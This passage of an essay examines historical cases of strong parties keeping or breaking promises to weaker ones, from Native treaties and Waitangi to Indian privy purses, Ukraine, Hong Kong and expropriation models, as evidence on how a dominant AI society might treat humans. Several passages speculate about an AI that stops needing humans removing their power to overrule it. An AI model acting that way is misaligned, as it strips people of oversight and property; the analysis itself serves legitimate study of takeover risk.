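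The Seminole of Florida resisted removal in a war that lasted from 1835 to 1842. It killed about 1,500 American soldiers, mostly through disease, and cost at least $30 million, six times what the government had agreed to pay for the Cherokee land. This fits Assadi's remark to Filan that weaker groups can often do a lot of damage even in a war they lose. CUNY Academic Commons' *Native Dispossession, Resistance, and Survival Beyond the Civil War* describes how the Cherokee and several other removed nations allied with the Confederacy in 1861, partly because they still didn't trust the federal government. About 7,000 Native men fought on the Confederate side.

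But these losses didn't make the United States keep its treaties. When nations that were sure to lose retaliated, the government used the retaliation as an excuse to take more from them. In 1862, starving Dakota in Minnesota rose up and killed several hundred settlers after payments due under their treaties failed to arrive. The army defeated them, the government hanged 38 men, and Congress cancelled all its treaties with the Dakota. After the Civil War, the government cited some nations' alliances with the Confederacy as grounds to demand more of their land.

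The people who gained from removal also didn't have to pay for it. Georgia raffled off Cherokee land to its citizens in 1832, three years before the Treaty of New Echota, and federal taxpayers later paid for the soldiers who carried out the removal. The state itself organised the seizure, so weak policing is only part of the explanation. There is little sign that the lottery winners feared Georgia would take their farms next, which counts against Assadi's claim that seizing one group's property makes everyone else fear for their own.

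Jefferson's policy was less violent than Jackson's, but it wasn't entirely fair. It too depended on Native nations selling most of their land. In 1803 he wrote privately that he would be glad to see influential Native people fall into debt at government trading posts, because they would then sell land to pay. The policy stopped working when the Cherokee became successful farmers and refused to sell.

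### Waitangi

The same shift happened faster in New Zealand. In 1840, the British Crown and more than 500 Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi. New Zealand then had about 2,000 settlers and perhaps 80,000 Māori, many of whom were armed with guns. The chiefs gave up sovereignty in the English text, but nearly all of them signed the Māori text, in which they gave up something closer to "governorship" and kept their full authority as chiefs. Both texts guaranteed Māori their land for as long as they wished to keep it.

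By about 1858 settlers outnumbered Māori. That year several tribes chose a Māori king, partly to stop further land sales. In 1863 British and colonial troops invaded the Waikato, the king's main territory, and the colonial government then confiscated about three million acres across the North Island, including land belonging to Māori who hadn't fought. In 1877 a judge called the Treaty of Waitangi a "simple nullity."

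The breach came within five years of the change in numbers, which supports the leverage explanation more clearly than the Cherokee case does. Māori could still impose heavy losses in 1863, and the British needed thousands of soldiers to beat them. Settlers apparently thought the land was worth a war, especially as Britain supplied and paid for many of the troops. After the war, much more land changed hands through a new court that turned tribal ownership into individual titles. Buyers could acquire these one at a time, so Māori who had made agreements as tribes now had to bargain as competing sellers.

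### A company that needed its partners

The Hudson's Bay Company, an English firm founded in 1670, dealt peacefully with the Cree and other peoples around Hudson Bay for much longer. For its first century it kept a few hundred men in scattered coastal posts. It depended on Native hunters for furs and often for food, so driving them away would have left it with nothing to sell. The company also had little reason to want the land for farms, because settlers would have disrupted the hunting.

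Competition also helped hunters. French traders, and later the North West Company of Montreal, offered them another market until the North West Company merged with the Hudson's Bay Company in 1821. Godoy (2015) argues more generally that rivalry among foreign traders helped local people negotiate better terms, but that they lost their bargaining power when Europeans wanted minerals or land for settlement.

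In 1869 the Hudson's Bay Company agreed to transfer its claim to a huge part of what is now Canada to the Canadian government for £300,000 and some land, without consulting the people who lived there. Two centuries of trade had protected Native people from the company because it wanted what they produced, but that did not protect them from the government, which wanted farms and a railway. Canada made treaties with the Plains nations in the 1870s, but after the bison had nearly disappeared, officials withheld food to make reluctant groups move to reserves.

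### Tasmania

Assadi considers Tasmania the clearest case in which taking everything may have benefited the stronger side. Rising seas had cut its people off from Australia about 12,000 years earlier, and he says they had no authorities the British could negotiate with. He infers that AIs would be most dangerous if a separate and extremely powerful AI society suddenly met human society.

The history of Tasmania suggests that negotiation was possible. The British settled the island in 1803 without a treaty and spread sheep across Aboriginal hunting grounds. In the fighting of the 1820s and early 1830s, Aboriginal Tasmanians killed about 200 colonists but lost many more people themselves. In 1830 the governor, George Arthur, sent about 2,200 men across the settled districts to drive out the Aboriginal people, and the men captured two. Arthur then relied on George Augustus Robinson, who travelled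 with Aboriginal guides and persuaded most of the survivors to stop fighting.

The British moved about 200 Aboriginal Tasmanians to Flinders Island, where most soon died. In 1846 eight survivors petitioned Queen Victoria, saying they had not been prisoners but had given up their country under an agreement. Arthur later called it a fatal error not to have made a treaty at the start. The British negotiated when Aboriginal resistance was expensive and neglected their promises once the survivors could no longer resist. The people did not die out entirely, as Assadi suggests, and thousands of Tasmanians today trace their descent from them.

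### Redress after a century

Some of the broken treaties later became enforceable, although the weaker side had no army by then.

| Promise | Breach | Redress |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Fort Laramie with the Sioux, 1868 | Congress took the Black Hills in 1877 | *United States v. Sioux Nation*, 1980: about $105 million, but no land |
| Treaties with the Creek Nation, 1832–66 | Oklahoma governed the reservation as if it had ended | *McGirt v. Oklahoma*, 2020: the reservation still exists for serious criminal cases |
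| Treaty of Waitangi, 1840 | The Crown confiscated Waikato land in the 1860s | Settlement of 1995: an apology, with land and money worth NZ$170 million |

The Sioux won the Fort Laramie treaty by fighting well enough to make the army abandon its forts on their land. The treaty allowed the United States to acquire more of the reservation only if three quarters of the adult men agreed. After gold was found in the Black Hills, Congress cut off food supplies until the Sioux surrendered the area, though only about a tenth of the men signed. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains cites this as a notable example of a cession obtained by manipulation. The Sioux have refused the compensation awarded for the land and still want it back.

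Courts alone can't explain why Native nations won redress. The Supreme Court had sided with the Cherokee in 1832 to little effect, and in 1903 it ruled that Congress could break treaties with Native nations whenever it chose. By 1980, officials routinely obeyed the Court in every kind of case, and making an exception for treaties would have been awkward. This is the best historical support for Assadi's hope that a weak group can be protected by law that the strong need for themselves. The Wilson Quarterly (1986) reported that the Court had decided seven cases involving Native Americans in its latest term, and that their leaders had largely stopped occupying buildings and were suing instead. But Congress could still take this protection away. The Creek won in 2020, by five votes to four, because Congress had never clearly ended their reservation, and they would have lost if it had.

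Lawmakers also had to let the claims be heard. Congress didn't give Native nations a general way to claim compensation for old losses until 1946, and in 1978 it passed a special law so that the Sioux could reargue a case they had lost. New Zealand's parliament set up a tribunal for Treaty claims in 1975 and in 1985 allowed it to consider claims going back to 1840. Māori had held reserved seats in parliament since 1867, and large protests pushed lawmakers to act. Yet those seats hadn't stopped Māori from losing land over the previous century, and Native Americans were less than 1% of the American population in 1980. In both countries, redress needed the support, or at least the acceptance, of people who had nothing to gain from it.

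Changing attitudes among the settler majority probably mattered more than indigenous people's own votes. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo extend their model to include activists who make it easier for the indigenous group to resist, such as the American veterans who joined the Standing Rock Sioux in protests against an oil pipeline. With activists in the model, settlers use less violence and pay more for the land. Humans would get this kind of help in an AI society only if some AIs cared about them or had reasons of their own to side with humans.

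Redress also cost the states little by the time it came. The Sioux award, $17.1 million for the land plus 5% simple interest for 103 years, was less than 0.02% of federal spending in 1980. Compound interest at the same rate would have brought it to about $2.6 billion. *McGirt* changed who could prosecute crimes but did not change who owned the land in Tulsa. New Zealand's settlements have returned some land, but common estimates put their value at 1–2% of what the tribes lost. A rich country could afford to honour old promises partly because it no longer had to give back most of what it had gained by breaking them.

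The prospect of such payments also could have done little to prevent the original breach. For someone with a yearly discount factor (δ) of 0.97, a payment 103 years away counts about 4% as much as the same payment today. A very patient AI would give the later payment more weight, but the prospect would deter it only if it expected that somebody could still make it pay.

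## Guarantees to princes, territories and foreign investors

Settler states wanted land they had promised to leave alone, so keeping their treaties would have meant giving up that land. Other strong parties have made promises that required little sacrifice to keep, or that outsiders wanted them to keep. Some kept those promises long after they could have safely broken them.

### The Indian princes

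When Britain left India in 1947, hereditary princes ruled more than 560 states covering at least two fifths of the country's territory. Most were too weak to survive alone, but a few could have caused serious trouble. Hyderabad, one of the largest, held out until the Indian army invaded in 1948. The new government wanted the others to join peacefully. By 1950 nearly all the princes had given up their states in return for "privy purses", fixed tax-free incomes for themselves and their successors. The constitution guaranteed these purses, which ranged from 5,000 to several million rupees a year.

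The princes gave up their armies and revenues within about two years, while the government was supposed to keep paying them indefinitely. By 1970 the purses cost about 48 million rupees a year, roughly 0.1% of central government spending. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi wanted to end them anyway, citing equality and the need to reduce the deficit. Some princes had also backed her opponents. The official statement of reasons for *The Constitution (Twenty-sixth Amendment) Act, 1971* objected to purses and privileges "unrelated to any current functions and social purposes".

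The law delayed Indira Gandhi's abolition of the princes' privy purses by about 15 months. In September 1970 an amendment to abolish them fell less than one vote short of the two thirds it needed in the upper house, the Rajya Sabha. The president then withdrew recognition from every prince by decree, but the Supreme Court ruled for the princes in December. Gandhi won a large majority in an early election, and Parliament passed the amendment in December 1971. During the Rajya Sabha's debate on the *Constitution (Twenty-sixth Amendment) Bill, 1971* (1971), one supporter, T. Chengalvaroyan, reminded members that Parliament had given itself the necessary power only in its previous session. The Supreme Court rejected a later challenge in *Raghunathrao Ganpatrao Etc. Etc. v. Union of India* (1993).

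The princes had nothing left to withhold from India, and breaking the promise did the country little harm. But by then they had received their purses for about 22 years. For someone with a yearly discount factor δ of 0.97, those payments are worth 49% as much as a permanent income.

This is a troubling precedent for Hanson's hope that humans could live on a retirement income in a world run by AIs, because income from old investments would also be unrelated to any current function. But a privy purse was a payment from the state. Hanson has in mind something closer to the princes' private property, much of which they kept.

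### Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads in Ukraine. Ukraine agreed to give them up and had sent the last of them to Russia by June 1996. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain promised in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994 to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to use force against it. They did not promise to defend it. They agreed to go to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if anyone threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult one another if questions arose about the promises.

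Russia was poor in 1994 and its army was in disarray. Over the next two decades it became much richer and rebuilt its forces, while Ukraine's army decayed. Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Its president, Vladimir Putin, argued that year that an uprising had created a new Ukrainian state, to which Russia had promised nothing. Russia launched a full invasion in 2022.

It is unclear how much leverage Ukraine had given up with its nuclear weapons. Russia controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed time and money to make the weapons usable. Keeping them would also have isolated Ukraine from the West. But a Ukraine with working weapons would have been far more dangerous to invade.

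Russia stood to lose trade, foreign investment and access to Western banks. The penalties after 2014 were fairly mild. From 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves and armed Ukraine, whose army fought much better than Russia had expected. The breach did Russia great harm, but the risk of that harm hadn't deterred it. A strong party can break a promise because it underestimates the consequences, and an AI could make the same mistake.

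### Hong Kong

Britain was in a weak position when it negotiated over Hong Kong. Its lease on most of the territory was due to end in 1997, and China could have cut off much of the water supply or taken the territory by force. In the Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984, China promised that Hong Kong would keep its own courts, currency, economic system and freedoms for 50 years after the handover. The two governments didn't agree on any court that could settle disputes about the declaration.

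China had good reason to keep this promise at first. In 1997 Hong Kong's economy was 18% as large as the mainland's, and foreign companies relied on its banks and courts to do business with China. By 2020 its economy was only about 2% as large. That June, after a year of mass protests, the Chinese government imposed a national security law without going through Hong Kong's legislature. In 2021 it cut the legislature's directly elected seats from 35 of 70 to 20 of 90.

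Britain says China broke the declaration. China replies that Britain has had no say in Hong Kong since 1997 and that the security law restored order. The timing of the law doesn't closely match Hong Kong's loss of leverage, since most of the city's economic decline relative to the mainland had happened by 2010. The protests seem to have mattered more, because they made autonomy look like a threat to Beijing's control.

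China left Hong Kong its currency, low taxes and open financial markets, which were still useful to the mainland. An AI might similarly respect property that helped the economy run, while removing any human power to overrule it.

### Åland and the Panama Canal

Åland is a group of islands between Sweden and Finland where nearly everyone spoke Swedish. In an unofficial vote in 1919, 95% of voters wanted to join Sweden. The League of Nations gave the islands to Finland in 1921. In return, Finland guaranteed their self-government, Swedish-language schools and limits on land purchases by outsiders.

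Finland has kept that guarantee for more than a century, although the islands have only about 30,000 people, 0.5% of Finland's population. The League was supposed to supervise the arrangement, but it dissolved in 1946. Finland then widened the islands' powers in 1951 and again in 1991. Finland's parliament can't change the autonomy law without the consent of Åland's own parliament.

Åland could do almost nothing to punish Finland for breaking its promise, but Sweden's interest in the islands partly explains why Finland kept it. In 1921 Finland had recently been through a civil war and wanted good relations with Sweden, which it still values. Swedish speakers elsewhere in Finland also had votes and often a party in government. Finland also gave up little that it wanted from the islands by making the promise.

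The United States had controlled the Panama Canal and a strip of land on either side since the early 1900s. In two treaties signed in 1977, it promised to hand the canal to Panama by the end of 1999, while keeping a right to defend the canal's neutrality. The Senate approved each treaty by 68 votes to 32, one more than the minimum.

In December 1989 the United States invaded Panama and overthrew its ruler, Manuel Noriega. Panama then abolished its army. The United States could easily have kept the canal after that, but handed it over on schedule ten years later.

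It is impressive that the promise outlasted Panama's military strength, but the United States had little to gain by breaking it. President Jimmy Carter had warned that defending the canal against a hostile population might take 100,000 troops, and saboteurs could have closed it easily. Other Latin American governments supported Panama. American ships could go on using the canal after the handover, and the largest tankers and aircraft carriers no longer fitted through it anyway. Even so, the completed handover came into question again in January 2025, when Donald Trump, who was about to return to the presidency, said the United States should take the canal back and refused to rule out force.

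### What happens once an investor's money is sunk

These few cases can't show how often strong parties keep promises. Foreign investment provides more cases, because a government has power over every mine and factory in its territory, and no court can force it to give back one it seizes.

In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described the investor's problem as an "obsolescing bargain". Suppose a company is thinking of building a copper mine. It can still go to another country, so the government offers it low taxes. Once it has built the mine, it can't take the mine away, so the government can raise taxes until the company is only just willing to stay, or seize the mine if local people can run it. The company weakens its own position further by training local engineers, much as people do when they train AI to do their jobs.

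Governments forced at least 1,535 foreign firms to give up their businesses between 1960 and 1976, according to a count by the political scientist Stephen Kobrin. *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries* (Kennedy, 1992) counts 598 "acts" of expropriation in 79 developing countries between 1960 and 1985. An act covers every firm a government takes in one industry in one year, so seizing 233 tea estates in Sri Lanka could count the same as seizing one huge oil company in Peru. *Government Corruption and Foreign Direct Investment Under the Threat of Expropriation* (Hajzler and Rosborough, 2016) counts 162 acts between 1990 and 2014.

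| Period | Acts of expropriation | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–85 | 598 | 23 |
| 1990–2006 | 46 | 3 |
| 2007–14 | 116 | 15 |

Most of the acts in the first period came in the 1970s, and Venezuela alone accounts for almost a quarter of those after 1990.

Kennedy summarises four reasons Kobrin gave for the fall in expropriations after the mid-1970s. Governments had already taken most of the mines and oil fields they wanted. Resentment of colonial rule was fading. Officials had become better at taxing and regulating foreign companies, so they had less need to own them. After the oil shocks, poorer countries also needed more foreign money.

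Only the last of these gives investors more leverage, and Kennedy doubts that it makes them safe. He found that 28 governments had carried out 374 of the 598 acts, usually after coming to power in a country that depended heavily on foreigners. Many of their leaders saw earlier rulers' contracts as illegitimate. Dependence on foreign companies could therefore provoke a seizure as well as deter one. In 1992 Kennedy warned Argentina against privatising its oil company, YPF. Argentina went ahead, a Spanish firm bought the company, and in 2012 the government took back control.

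Indira Gandhi's government is also on Kennedy's list of 28, so foreign owners in India had good reason to fear being next. Assadi's argument relies on this kind of fear, but the fear didn't stop the government from ending the princes' incomes.

In *Reassessing the link between political stability and expropriation propensity*, Minor disputes Kennedy's explanation and forecast. He reran an earlier analysis of 50 countries and found that changes in political violence explained only 6.5% of the variation in how much the countries seized. Unstable export earnings were a better predictor. He thought a new wave was unlikely because most privatised businesses went to local buyers. The rise in seizures after 2006 suggests he was too optimistic, although they stayed well below their earlier peak.

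Governments seem to seize assets out of temptation as well as need. *Price or politics* (Duncan, 2006) shows that governments seized mineral businesses more often when prices were high, even in Australia and Canada. Hajzler and Rosborough also cite evidence that governments are more likely to take over oil projects when the foreign company's share of the revenue is large. The deals that most favor the weaker side may therefore be the least secure.

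### A host that wants more investment

Firms invest even in countries whose governments could seize their assets. Thomas and Worrall's *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (1990; final version published 1994) explains how this can work when only the hope of future investment restrains the government.

In each round the company decides how much to invest, and so how much to put at risk. The government then either pays it as agreed or seizes all the output. After a seizure, the company never invests again (the grim trigger). The government can't run the project alone.

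Suppose a company that invests I in a year produces output worth 4√I. The most profitable investment is 4, which produces 8 and leaves a profit of 4. If the government's δ is 0.9, it must receive at least 0.8 a year out of that profit, because 0.8 a year forever is worth 8, the same as seizing one year's output. If its δ is 0.5, it must receive the whole profit. If its δ is lower still, the company can't safely invest that much.

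The company does even better if it starts small and makes the government wait for its share, because a government that expects payments soon has more to lose. With a δ of 0.9 for both sides, the company's best plan looks like this:

| Year | Company invests | Government receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| 6 and later | 4.0 | 0.8 |

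Thomas and Worrall cite evidence that chemical firms have used the same idea, building plants in stages, even when this was less efficient, so that they would have something new to offer if a government put pressure on them. Imperial Oil resumed a cancelled tar sands project in Canada in six stages. The princes and Ukraine instead quickly handed over what gave them leverage, in return for promises with no end date.

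Humans could also release things an AI needed, such as chips or access to factories, in stages, but this would work only while they had something new to offer. The model also changes if the government learns to run the project and could make a profit of w a year alone after a seizure. It would then have to receive at least 0.8 + 0.9w a year to keep the deal. That is 2.6 when w is 2. When w is 3.5, it is 3.95, which leaves the company almost nothing. If w is above about 3.6, no deal would keep the government from seizing the project.

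Punishment can also fail because the punisher has used all of it. A 1962 American law, the Hickenlooper Amendment, required the president to suspend aid to countries that seized American property and didn't take steps to pay for it. The United States used it against Sri Lanka in 1963, after Sri Lanka's government had taken some oil companies' facilities. Sri Lanka had already lost its aid, so it took nearly all the remaining facilities. Humans who cut an AI off completely after one theft would likewise have nothing left to deter the next.

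### Comparing the promises

| Promise to | Remaining leverage | Outside enforcers | Cost of keeping it | Domestic law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native nations and Māori | Falling, then slight | None by the time of the breach | High, because settlers wanted the land | Gave little protection for a century | Often broken, with some redress later |
| Indian princes | Almost none | None | Very low | Guaranteed the purses until Parliament changed the constitution | Broken after about 22 years |
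| Ukraine | An army, but no nuclear weapons | Powerful states with no duty to fight | High, because Russia wanted control | Did little to restrain the president | Broken after 20 years |
| Hong Kong | Businesses and people could leave | Britain, but no court | Rising, because protests threatened control | Beijing had the final say | Partly broken after 23 years, though China denies it |
| Åland | Almost none | Sweden, and the League until 1946 | Low | Changes need Åland's consent | Kept for over a century |
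| Panama | Unrest and sabotage | Latin American governments | Low, because American ships kept access | Senate-approved treaties | Kept |
| Foreign investors | Future investment | Arbitrators and home governments | Highest when prices boom | Varies | Usually kept |

The strong side could break these promises once the weak side lost its leverage, but that loss doesn't predict which ones it broke. Åland and the princes were about equally helpless, and both promises put little burden on the strong side. But only Åland had a friendly neighbour and a say over changes in the law. The law protected Åland only because Finland was willing to obey it, so Åland's case supports Assadi's hope about law only if AIs would have a similar reason to obey.

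Outside enforcers don't always make the strong side keep its promises either. Sweden's interest probably helped Åland, but far more powerful states failed to deter Russia. The difference may be how much the strong side wanted what it had promised to leave alone, since a mild penalty is enough when the temptation is small. With AI, much would again depend on whether its goals were insatiable.

### What the record leaves out

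Few people write about a government that keeps paying a pension or respecting a border, so a list of famous cases exaggerates how often strong parties cheat. The investment figures partly correct for this. By 1976, expropriating governments had taken businesses worth only about 4.4% of all foreign investment in their countries. Hajzler and Rosborough found that 92 developing countries had no expropriations between 1990 and 2014, while 44 had at least one.

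But those figures also leave out losses. Investors avoid governments they distrust, so many of the deals most likely to fail never happen. Governments can also take property through taxes without formally seizing it. Thomas and Worrall note that Britain raised its basic tax on North Sea oil from 45% to 75% between 1978 and 1982. Expropriations may therefore have fallen partly because governments switched from seizing property to taxing it, like Olson's stationary bandit.

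A promise can also look safe until shortly before it fails. In 2013 both the Budapest Memorandum and the Joint Declaration would have counted as largely kept. In both Åland and Panama, the stronger side gave up little by keeping its promise, neighbours had an interest in the outcome, and there was legal protection. With so few cases, nobody can tell which of these mattered most.

Every strong party in these cases was a human government that needed other people. Finland wanted Sweden's friendship, China wanted foreign capital, and the United States wanted a working canal and allies in Latin America. All of them relied on soldiers, officials and taxpayers who could refuse to cooperate. An AI that did not need humans might have none of these reasons for restraint. It might also lack some of the motives for breaking guarantees, such as national pride and resentment of colonial rule, which led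 some governments to seize foreign businesses even when this damaged their own economies.
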